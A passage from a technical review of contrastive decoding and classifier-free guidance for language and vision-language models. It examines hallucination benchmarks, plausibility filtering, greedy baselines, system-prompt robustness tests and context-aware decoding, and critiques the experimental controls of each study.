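Noise hides objects, and when the model was given only the noisy COCO pictures used as the reference, it answered "yes" just 28.2% of the time. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes". This raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. A useful reference should exaggerate the target's faults, but the noisy picture makes the model miss objects rather than report ones that aren't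 there.

Yin and colleagues then repeated the test with sampling and added a condition with the filter but no contrast. On GQA's misleading questions, the filter alone raised LLaVA's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and VCD raised it to 76.4%. They conclude that the filter accounts for nearly all of the gain, which fits the GQA result well but fits others less well. On COCO's random questions, VCD gained 4.2 points (from 83.6% to 87.8%) and the filter alone gained 1.8. The other 2.4 points are not evidence that VCD recognises objects better, because its share of "yes" answers also rose, from 39.8% to 46.4%.

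In captioning, where there is no "yes" answer to favour, VCD raised the share of captions that named an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4% under greedy decoding.

### Contrast, filter and noise in image captions

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, studied captions in more detail and included newer models. They had each model describe 500 COCO pictures and scored the captions with CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption names against a list of those in the picture. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object, so lower is better. Every filter uses β = 0.1.

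| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with filter | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with filter | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On Qwen and InternVL, the filter alone came close to it, and adding a contrast undid much or nearly all of the filter's benefit. SID on LLaVA was the exception, beating the filter alone by 1.6 points. With 500 captions, each of these percentages has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so this difference may well be due to chance. The percentages also can't be compared reliably between papers. Yin and colleagues measured a different rate for LLaVA with greedy decoding, 21.6%, perhaps because their captions were shorter.

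Bendre and colleagues compared sampling, the filter alone and greedy decoding on LLaVA-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 60 questions about pictures. The scores were, respectively, 56.1, 56.7 and 62.1 for LLaVA; 73.9, 80.6 and 83.6 for Qwen; and 76.3, 77.1 and 79.3 for InternVL. As with captions, greedy decoding scored highest and sampling lowest, but the filter closed most of the gap between them only on Qwen.

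At the usual setting of β = 0.1, the filter still allows plenty of variation in longer answers, so "reduces sampling to greedy decoding" is too strong a description. Bendre and colleagues compared sampled and greedy answers from LLaVA by dividing the number of distinct tokens the two answers share by the number that occur in either. This overlap was 0.34 without the filter, 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 1. The filter's benefit for captions probably comes from removing very unlikely tokens, as nucleus sampling also does.

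On LLaVA, they also replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of captions contained hallucinated objects, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself. The noise contains no information about the picture, so any gain over sampling in the noise versions must come from the filter and chance.

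A method could still help in ways the final scores don't show, so Bendre and colleagues examined the contrast directly. They took the POPE questions about COCO pictures to which LLaVA answered "yes", 257 times wrongly and 3,453 times correctly, and recorded how far the contrast moved each answer towards "yes" or "no". Their selectivity measure is the probability that the contrast moved a randomly chosen wrong "yes" further towards "no", or less far towards "yes", than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfectly selective contrast would score 1, and one no better than chance would score 0.5.

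VCD scored 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), so its contrast did not separate wrong answers from right ones. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The measure was sensitive enough to detect a separation, since an artificial contrast built from the model's internal signals about whether the object was there scored about 0.88.

ICD and SID did better, at 0.639 and 0.691. But ICD's shifts were too small to change most answers, and SID pushed wrong answers towards "yes" too, though less strongly than right ones. Adding the same constant to every answer's "yes" score gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for SID, the best of the three. Bendre and colleagues picked the constant on the same questions they scored, which favours it, but only slightly, because they fitted a single number to 9,000 questions.

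### A partial defence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that the filter and the push towards "yes" distort the usual scores. They add that contrasts change the wording of captions, which affects the objects the model mentions next. In an experiment with 120 pictures, they had the model continue captions after either neutral or colourful text. The share of continuations with a hallucinated object was 20% after neutral text and 31.7% after colourful text, even though the colourful text named no new objects.

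To avoid these problems, their own test asks the model which of five objects is in a picture. Before any filtering, they check whether the contrast is larger for the true object than the average for the four false ones. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, VCD passed this check on only 41.6% of 2,000 pictures, SID on 74.7%, ICD on 93.6% and a fourth method, AvisC, on 98.3%. AvisC's reference condition keeps only the parts of the picture that attract unusually strong attention. Accuracy was 71.1% without a contrast, 69.2% with VCD and 83.1% with AvisC. Tripling α to 3 lowered VCD's accuracy to 63.3% and raised AvisC's to 87.2%, as one would expect if VCD's contrast often points the wrong way and AvisC's rarely does.

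So contrasts differ a great deal, and the verdict on VCD need not apply to all of them. But Chen and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 1, with no greedy baseline, so the gain may still come from moving sampling towards greedy decoding. A nearly uniform reference does this even without a filter, because it acts like a lower temperature. Such a reference would also pass their check whenever the model already favoured the true object.

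Their results on POPE add to this doubt. They present AvisC as a real improvement because it found more of the objects that were present (76.0% instead of 74.4%) and invented fewer that were absent (7.0% instead of 8.1%). However, Bendre and colleagues' counts for LLaVA with plain greedy decoding, also on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures, give 76.7% and 5.7%, which are both better. This comparison is rough because the two set-ups may differ in details such as the prompt, but it suggests that greedy decoding could account for the whole improvement.

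### Tests on text alone

*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) provides the clearest comparable test on text. It uses looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before predicting a token. The LoopCD method subtracts a prediction made after an early pass from the final one. The paper compares this with greedy decoding and with a contrast against a version of the final state blurred by random noise, using the same filter at β = 0.1. It also tests a form of guidance that, at uncertain tokens only, subtracts the prediction obtained after adding the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH-500) and a programming test (HumanEval).

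| Test and model | Greedy | Noise subtracted | Early pass subtracted | "OUTPUT ERROR" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Huginn | 33.2 | 33.4 | 36.6 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, Ouro | 78.7 | 77.0 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
| MATH-500, Huginn | 13.6 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| MATH-500, Ouro | 50.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 54.2 |
| HumanEval, Huginn | 24.4 | 23.8 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
| HumanEval, Ouro | 69.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 70.7 |

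Subtracting the early pass beat both greedy decoding and noise in every row, so the content of the contrast does seem to matter here. The margin is probably somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues tried up to nine settings of their own method for each test and reported the best, but used only one setting for the noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Huginn's six-point gain there means ten more solved. The "OUTPUT ERROR" column is closer to this report's subject, since it contrasts one model's predictions under two texts. Its results are mixed, with a clear gain for Ouro on MATH-500 and a loss on GSM8K.

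*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) contrasts two prompts to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads that reasoning twice, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The method multiplies the difference between the two predictions by 5, adds it to the logits of Qwen3-32B, and samples from the tokens that were likely under Qwen3-32B alone. Across seven benchmarks, this shortened the reasoning by 31% and lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 69.9%. Reversing the sign of the difference made the reasoning longer. The filter can't explain this opposite effect, because it is the same for both signs.

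The contrast was also selective. Between 65% and 89% of the tokens it removed came after the correct answer had first appeared, when further checking was mostly wasted. A fixed ban on words like "wait", which applies at every step, removed only 20% of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. On POPE, however, a constant did better than the contrast.

### How far the criticism carries over

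Whether the filter can explain a contrast's gain depends on the baseline. If the baseline is greedy decoding, the gain cannot come from a shift towards greedy decoding. This applies to the system prompt experiments in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, which run at temperature 0. If the baseline is sampling, the filter remains a possible explanation until someone has tested it alone.

A uniform push is still a problem under greedy decoding, since Yin and colleagues found the extra "yes" answers there too. Many similar effects are possible in text. A contrast may make every answer longer, more informal or more likely to be a refusal, and a benchmark that rewards this will show a gain. For example, a contrast between a safe and an unsafe prompt could score well on harmful requests by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

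Greedy decoding can also be too weak a baseline. It suits questions with one right answer, but it tends to repeat itself in open-ended writing. On Wikipedia continuations by GPT-2 XL, Li and colleagues measured a MAUVE score of 0.05 for greedy decoding and 0.87 for nucleus sampling, so beating greedy decoding there is weak evidence for a method. Their own method reached 0.92 when it searched for the highest-scoring text, but 0.85 when it sampled, slightly below nucleus sampling. With sampling, it still stayed on topic better than nucleus sampling, with a coherence score of 0.68 against 0.57. It is unclear how much of that advantage the filter alone would have produced.

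One reason to expect more from contrasting prompts than from blurring pictures is that whoever writes the reference prompt can read the model's output under it and check that it shows the behaviour to be removed. This does not guarantee an improvement. ICD's reference prompt is a misleading instruction that tells the model it is a confused object detector. In Chen and colleagues' five-object test, subtracting the predictions made under this instruction raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.5%. It lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8% with InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, where the instruction reached only the component that extracts features from the picture.

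### Controls for a convincing study

To credit a gain to the contrast, researchers need to rule out cheaper explanations:

- Include both greedy decoding and a sensible form of sampling without any contrast. For tasks with a single right answer, greedy decoding is usually the one to beat. For stories and essays it is nucleus sampling.
- If the method samples, run the filter alone at the same β, and also a lower temperature, because a contrast can sharpen predictions without a filter. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), which uses contrastive decoding to write training text, includes a filter-only condition.
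- Try a constant push in the direction in which the contrast moves the answers. On a yes/no test this is a single number. For an instruction, the nearest equivalent is to put it more forcefully in the prompt. Luo and Chen asked the large model directly to be brief, which came close to their method on Qwen3-32B but removed only about a third as much reasoning on two other models.
- Replace the contrast with noise of the same size, or shuffle its values among the tokens that pass the filter. Reversing its sign should reverse the effect.
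- Count corrected and spoiled answers separately. In the five-object test, SID corrected 288 answers and spoiled 81, while AvisC corrected 255 and spoiled 15. Their accuracies, 81.5% and 83.1%, hardly show this difference.
- Give every condition the same amount of tuning, on questions that don't count towards the result, and report margins of error. Luo and Chen chose their guidance strength on a separate mathematics competition and then used it unchanged for every model and benchmark.

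## Prompt against no prompt: classifier-free guidance for text

The simplest form of classifier-free guidance for text subtracts the model's prediction without the prompt. At each step, the software runs the model once on the prompt and the answer so far, and once on only the answer so far. It combines the two sets of logits with the guidance formula, picks a token and adds it to both contexts.

Without the prompt, the reference context would be empty at the first step, and a model needs at least one token to make a prediction. Sanchez and colleagues therefore started the reference context with the last token of the prompt. If that token is a colon, the first reference prediction is of what usually follows a colon.

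As the answer grows, the reference context contains more clues about the prompt. In one example, the chat model GPT4All received an instruction to respond enthusiastically and a user's question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It gave a neutral summary without guidance, but began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" at a guidance strength of 4. After such an opening, enthusiastic words become more likely even without the instruction, so the contrast in their favour shrinks. Guidance towards a tone probably has most of its effect in the first few words, and again wherever the answer drifts back to neutral.

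### The cost of a second pass

The software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. These results depend on everything before the token, so the two contexts need separate caches even where their text is identical. Both contexts use the same copy of the model's parameters in memory, but the computation per token roughly doubles.

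Guidance can more than double the running time. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) timed five benchmarks on a single graphics processor. With guidance at every token, Qwen3-14B took 12,411 seconds instead of 4,547, and Ling-mini-2.0 took 3,142 instead of 1,288. These totals also depend on the length of the answers, which guidance can change.

When the reference comes from a small model, speculative decoding can make up some of the added time: the small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) used the small model's predictions for both drafting and the contrast. They calculated that this would make generation on GSM8K 3.3 times as fast as with the large model alone, but did not time it. Guidance with a single model has no small-model predictions to reuse.

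### What should replace the prompt?

Unlike an image generator, a language model isn't trained on an empty condition, and Yang and colleagues argue that this makes an empty reference poorly calibrated. Sanchez and colleagues reply that language models' training data includes texts with all sorts of beginnings. This argument is most convincing for base models, which have had no post-training. A chat model is post-trained to reply to messages, and few of its post-training examples resemble a reply without a message.

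*Surface Form Competition* (2021) had already run into the problem when scoring possible answers to questions. It divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. The probability without the question varied wildly for GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because many of the answers are extremely rare on web pages. Errors in the reference probability carry over into guidance. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1% where a good estimate would be 1%, guidance at α = 0.5 makes that token's weight √10, or about 3.2, times too large.

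The paper's remedy was to put a short neutral opening, such as the word "because", before the answer. This opening was usually the end of the question. Keeping only the last token of the prompt is a minimal version of this. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the prompt with random tokens, and reports better results on several datasets with this form of guidance.

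The reference can also use a negative prompt, which describes what the output should avoid. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* gives "bad quality, deformed" as a common choice for images. In a text example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt asked for a very concise description of a dragon, and the negative prompt was "Describe its flying ability." The unguided answer called the dragon "capable of flight". The guided answer left out this phrase but still mentioned the dragon's wings.

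A negative prompt's effect depends on what the model would write if it followed that prompt. In the dragon example, the answer so far is about a dragon in both contexts, so the topic mostly cancels and the contrast is mainly about flight. With an empty reference, the contrast includes everything the prompt contributes, including the topic. Sanchez and colleagues found that after the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", this contrast favoured tokens such as "dragon" and "Cathedral" and penalised "1913", "Queensland" and "hostages". This helps the model stay on topic, but if the model neglects one instruction in a long prompt, guidance against an empty reference strengthens the rest of the prompt as well as that instruction.

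### Results from 2023

Sanchez and colleagues first tested guidance on nine benchmarks with short answers, using the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA model families. At α = 0.5 (γ = 1.5 in their notation), LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, the last-word test, which put it above PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that scored 77.9%. But LLaMA-7B fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. It also lost accuracy on BoolQ (yes/no questions) and WinoGrande (working out whom or what a sentence refers to). It improved on the other six benchmarks. LLaMA-65B gained and lost accuracy on the same benchmarks as LLaMA-7B.

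Sanchez and colleagues did not know why the results differed between tasks. One possibility is that guidance penalises answers that are common in general. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" at 50% and "Lyon" at 35%, and that without the question these probabilities are 2% and 0.2%. At α = 0.5, "Paris" gets a weight of 0.50^1.5 / 0.02^0.5 = 2.5 and "Lyon" gets 0.35^1.5 / 0.002^0.5 = 4.6, so "Lyon" wins. The target prediction already reflects how common each answer is, so discounting common answers again can replace a right answer with a wrong one. On LAMBADA the same discount helps, because these models make too little use of distant context, as the work on coherence boosting showed.

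The arithmetic experiments used WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, with prompts that contained worked examples. Weak guidance raised both accuracy and the share of answers in a usable format. With strong guidance, nearly all the answers stayed well formed, but accuracy fell. Guidance makes the output look more like the examples in the prompt, but this doesn't ensure that the reasoning is correct.

Guidance also affected form in programming. CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, was prompted to write a function that returns a red square in a particular data type. Of 1,600 attempts, 289 returned the right type without guidance and 546 did at α = 1.

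The best-known result concerns chatbots. Sanchez and colleagues combined 25 system prompts with 46 user questions and had GPT4All-J answer with and without guidance, at randomly chosen strengths. The negative prompt was the model's default system prompt. In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes. At α = 2, they preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's question. Relevance declined only from α = 3 upwards.

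The 75% is the highest figure among six strengths. If the votes were split evenly, each strength had about 100, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. Both answers were sampled, so some of the preference may also come from sharper predictions. On another model, Falcon-7B, guidance lowered the average entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over different tokens, from 5.4 to 4.7. The comparison also left out the simplest alternative, a more strongly worded system prompt.

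### The claim that guidance equals doubling the parameters

Sanchez and colleagues state in the abstract of the version published in 2024 that guidance brings "improvements equivalent to a model with twice the parameter-count". Even if this were true, guidance would save no computation when generating text, because it needs two passes through the model, which take about as much computation as one pass through a model twice the size. However, the smaller model's parameters would take up half the memory, and it would take less computation to train.

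The evidence is a statistical comparison of 15 models at equal computation. On five of the nine benchmarks, guided models and larger unguided models did not differ significantly at the 1% level. Of the other four, guided models did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and larger models did better on TriviaQA and WinoGrande. But with so few models, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Two of the five, HellaSwag and PIQA, had p-values of 0.012 and 0.030, which are significant at the more usual 5% level. The comparison also used the best guidance strength for each guided model, which biases the results towards guidance.

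The Pythia models allow a more direct check because one has 1.4 billion parameters and another has exactly twice as many. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with guidance fixed at α = 0.5.

| Benchmark | 1.4B | 1.4B, guided | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge set | 28.6 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| ARC, easy set | 53.8 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| BoolQ | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| HellaSwag | 52.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 |
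| PIQA | 71.1 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| SciQ | 79.4 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| TriviaQA | 15.9 | 15.9 | 22.1 |
| WinoGrande | 57.4 | 56.0 | 60.1 |
| LAMBADA | 61.6 | 72.7 | 64.6 |

The larger model beats the small model with guidance on six of the nine benchmarks. Guidance raises the small model's average from 53.7% to 56.6%, close to the larger model's 57.7%, but much of that gain comes from LAMBADA. On the other eight benchmarks, guidance closes less than half of the gap, and it closes none of it on TriviaQA, where a larger model's extra knowledge matters most. This is to be expected, since guidance can only make better use of the knowledge a model already has.

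### System prompts on a newer chat model

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model already trained to follow instructions. The reference context was the conversation without its system prompt. On one benchmark, S-RULES, they also tried removing only the rules from the system prompt. They used the plausibility filter at β = 0.1.

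They then repeated the experiment on a version of the model trained further on realistic system prompts. The training included direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives pass rates in percent, with α = 0.5 throughout. The S-RULES results use the better of the two references.

| Test | Original | Original, guided | Trained | Trained, guided |
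|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| S-RULES | 62.3 | 63.5 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| S-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Only the original model's gains on distractors and S-IFEval are clearly larger than the margins of error, which are about 4 points for these two tests. Using the best strength for each test raises the scores slightly, to 78.8% and 77.2%.

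The distractor test fills the conversation with 5 to 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as translation, and checks whether the model still follows its system prompt. Guidance suits this test well because the demonstrations are in both contexts, so their influence mostly cancels in the contrast, while the system prompt's influence remains. S-IFEval puts precise requirements in the system prompt, for example that the whole response be in quotation marks. As in the distractor test, the model can comply but gives the instruction too little weight.

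Guidance helped less on S-RULES and TensorTrust, which contain many messages from users who try to talk the model out of its rules. In the guidance experiment, the S-RULES score rose only from 62.3% without guidance to 64.0% with it. The gain looks larger in the paper's summary table, which lists an unguided score of 54.9%.

After the additional training, guidance added at most about 1 point. Training alone did better than guidance alone on every test. Sanchez and colleagues had found that guidance and instruction tuning change a model's predictions in different ways, and hoped the two might complement each other. For system prompts, at least, guidance seems to add little when the model has been trained well. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for following the system prompt. That would explain why it helps most when those mechanisms are present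 but weak.

### Guidance only where the model is uncertain

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before giving an answer, and most of those tokens are easy to predict. Yang and colleagues measured each prediction's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

A prediction that gives one token 95% and another 5% has an entropy of 0.20, and an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, wrong answers had higher total entropy than correct ones, mainly because of a few very uncertain tokens.

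The method applies guidance only to those tokens. It first computes the ordinary prediction. If the entropy of that prediction is below a threshold, it picks a token as usual, without a second pass. Otherwise, it adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the context, computes another prediction to serve as the reference, and removes the words. It then combines the two predictions at α = 0.5. The second pass can reuse the existing cache because its context is the original context plus two words. With an entropy threshold of 0.5, the method took 16% longer than ordinary decoding on Qwen3-14B and 12% longer on Ling-mini-2.0.

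The table compares this with no guidance and with guidance at every token. The first three columns of figures are averages over six benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with greedy decoding. The last three are for AIME 2024 with sampling, averaged over eight runs. The threshold is 0.5 throughout, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens | AIME, no guidance | AIME, every token | AIME, uncertain tokens |
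|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 79.6 | 72.9 | 84.6 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B gained the most, partly because guidance fixed a problem with greedy decoding. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model repeated itself so much under greedy decoding that it scored only 29.3%. Selective guidance raised this to 51.5%, which accounts for about a third of the improvement in the average. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that guidance counteracts the repetition that spoils greedy decoding in image generators. Sampling, the usual remedy for repetition in text, might have fixed much of the problem without any contrast between predictions.

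The AIME results avoid this difficulty because they use sampling. Across the five models, selective guidance gained 3.3 points on average, while guidance at every token lost 2.2. But AIME has only 30 problems, so each model's score rests on 240 answers and has a standard error of up to about 3 points. Ling-mini-2.0 gained 5 points even when the threshold was so high that guidance affected only 0.01% of its tokens, so that gain is probably mostly chance. Yang and colleagues highlight the same model's gain of 11.25 points, but this comes from the best of five thresholds.

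The comparison between selective guidance and guidance at every token also changes both which tokens are guided and the reference prompt. When guidance applied to every token, the reference's entire prompt was "OUTPUT ERROR". In the selective method, these words come after the full question and the answer so far. A more direct test on Qwen3-8B used the selective method's reference and divided tokens at an entropy of 1.5. The model solved 78.3% of the AIME problems with guidance only above this value, 71.7% with guidance only below it, and 73.8% with no guidance. This supports the idea that guidance does harm at confident, low-entropy tokens, though the loss was only five of 240 answers.

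It is less clear why the words "OUTPUT ERROR" help. Yang and colleagues tried other cues on DeepSeek-R1-7B, and phrases about errors worked best. But "OUTPUT CORRECT" and even "apple" also beat no guidance, and they leave the reason as an open question. These tests used greedy decoding and included GPQA, so perhaps almost any disturbance was enough to break some of the loops. Cues written for a particular task did little or no better than "OUTPUT ERROR". "SYNTAX ERROR" did exactly as well on programming, and with "Bad Reasoning" the model solved three more of 500 mathematics problems. Yu, So and Park got mixed results with "OUTPUT ERROR" on looped models, as described earlier.

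Yang and colleagues also replaced the guidance formula with log p(target) − α log p(reference), a form of contrastive decoding. Applied at every token, this gave Ling-mini-2.0 an accuracy of 65.0% on AIME at α = 0.5, but only 3.3% at α = 1.5. Accuracy fell because an α above 1 favours tokens that are unlikely under both predictions. When both predictions give a token the same probability p, its score is (1 − α) log p, which increases as p falls if α is above 1. In the guidance formula, the weights 1 + α and −α always add up to 1, so the score in this case is log p, and more likely tokens score higher at any guidance strength.

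A later method, *SPREG* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), compares each token's entropy with that of the previous ten. After a sharp rise, it applies guidance for one to three tokens and then pauses for 30. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B went from 17 to 23 correct answers out of 30, which the paper presents as its main result. Over all 1,744 questions from seven benchmarks, however, the total rose only from 939 to 948, after 37,222 interventions. Scores on GPQA and MATH-500 fell slightly. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot correct mistakes the model makes with confidence, because it intervenes only when the model is uncertain.

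### When guidance at every token hurts

The longer a model reasons, the more likely guidance is to introduce a harmful change. Guidance leaves most confident predictions the same, because the top token is much more probable than the others. But if it makes a harmful change at one token in 10,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with guidance at every token repeatedly made and retracted a mathematical claim without reaching a conclusion.

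The plausibility filter should prevent many of these changes. At β = 0.1, a token with a probability above 91% is the only one that passes, so no contrast can replace it. The software could skip the second pass at such tokens. Yang and colleagues' formula for guidance at every token has no filter, so their results may overstate the harm that a filtered version would do. Mu and colleagues used a filter and found that it brought modest gains.

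Guidance also reduces variety, which matters when a user can generate many answers and keep the best. With CodeGen-350M on HumanEval, a strength of 0.1 raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%. At α = 1, both were worse than without guidance, at 8.6% and 17.6%. Some hard problems that the model had occasionally solved by luck became impossible for it. (The paper also reports results for models with 2 and 6 billion parameters, but the figures for the two are identical, apparently through a copying error.)

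Finally, guidance may help little when the prompt already works well. In Sanchez and colleagues' French-to-English translation tests, Bloom-3B scored 14.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Guidance at α = 0.1 raised the score to 15.8, but at α = 0.25 the gain disappeared. Adding one example translation to the prompt raised the unguided score to 29.8, and guidance then lowered it. The example improved the score by nearly ten times as much as guidance had, and it didn't require the second pass per token that guidance does.

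## With and without a document or a user profile

A model that answers a question about a supplied document can use the document or what it learned in training. One way to give the document more weight is to compute the model's predictions with and without the document, keeping the question in both prompts, and amplify the difference. That difference comes mainly from the document. If the second prompt were empty, guidance would also amplify the effect of the question.

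### A document against the model's memory

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced this as context-aware decoding (CAD). It uses the guidance formula, with the prediction made without the document as the reference. In their example, LLaMA read that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many it had won. Invented probabilities show how guidance can correct this:

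| Token | Without document | With document | Guided, α = 0.5 | Guided, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Three | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Four | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The document more than doubles the probability of "Three", but "Two" is still the most likely because it was far more likely to begin with. At guidance strengths above about 0.47, "Three" becomes the most likely.

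Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions (NQ), which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia text, and on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each document with another name and counts the replacement as correct. At α = 1, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on NQ. On MemoTrap, where the model has to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than early", its score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. These tests used greedy decoding, so sharper sampling can't explain the gains, though it may explain part of the improvement in news summaries, where the baseline was nucleus sampling.

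Larger models gained more on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, but they had needed less correction with coherence boosting, which contrasts a long context with a short one. Perhaps larger models use distant text better but also have more memorised facts to override. FLAN-T5, which had been trained on NQ, gained much less. Its 11-billion-parameter version's score rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on NQ.

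### Wrong, irrelevant and unnecessary documents

If "Two" were "Paris" and "Three" were "Lyon", the table could describe a model that has to name the capital of France after reading a document that wrongly gives Lyon as the answer. The same arithmetic would then replace a correct answer with a false one. Because the probabilities are identical in both cases, no rule that uses only these probabilities can get both right.

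Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, measured this with questions matched to each model's knowledge. They first asked the model three versions of each question without a document to find out what it knew, then supplied a correct or incorrect document. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for 400 questions of each kind. Greedy decoding here means ordinary decoding with the document. The last two methods, AdaCAD and adaptive regime routing, adjust the guidance strength at every token.

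| Model and method | Only document right | Only memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, greedy | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAD | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
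| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive routing | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

When the document was wrong, greedy decoding already followed it almost every time, so there were few correct answers for CAD to make wrong. In the France example, all the models answered "Lyon" without any guidance. Losses were larger when the document was correct, often because CAD changed where the answer ended. Llama gave the right country, Sudan, but then kept copying the document. Qwen stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". A third model, Mistral-7B, produced rows of underscores.

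These problems arise because the contrast also affects the token that ends the answer. If the document makes stopping slightly more or less likely, guidance exaggerates the change. A plausibility filter would probably remove the underscores, but it might not prevent early stopping, since ending the answer can be quite plausible. The exact-match score overstates the damage, because it counts a correct name followed by extra words as wrong.

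CAD can also miss an answer that the model would give without the document and that the document confirms. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays Zoey in *I Love You, Man*, and supplied a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". CAD gave the character instead of the actress, whom ordinary sampling had named correctly. Suppose the passage raises "Rashida" from 60% to 70% and "Zooey" from 2% to 25%. At α = 1, their weights are 0.70²/0.60 = 0.8 and 0.25²/0.02 = 3.1, so "Zooey" wins. CAD favours words whose probability the document raises by a large factor, and the probability of an already likely answer can't rise by much.

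Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example in which a model could correctly date the normalisation of relations between the US and China to January 1, 1979. When given a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978, it answered "1978", with or without CAD. On a set of questions with such distracting passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.4% without the passage, 36.2% with it and 11.4% with CAD.

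### Setting the strength from the conflict

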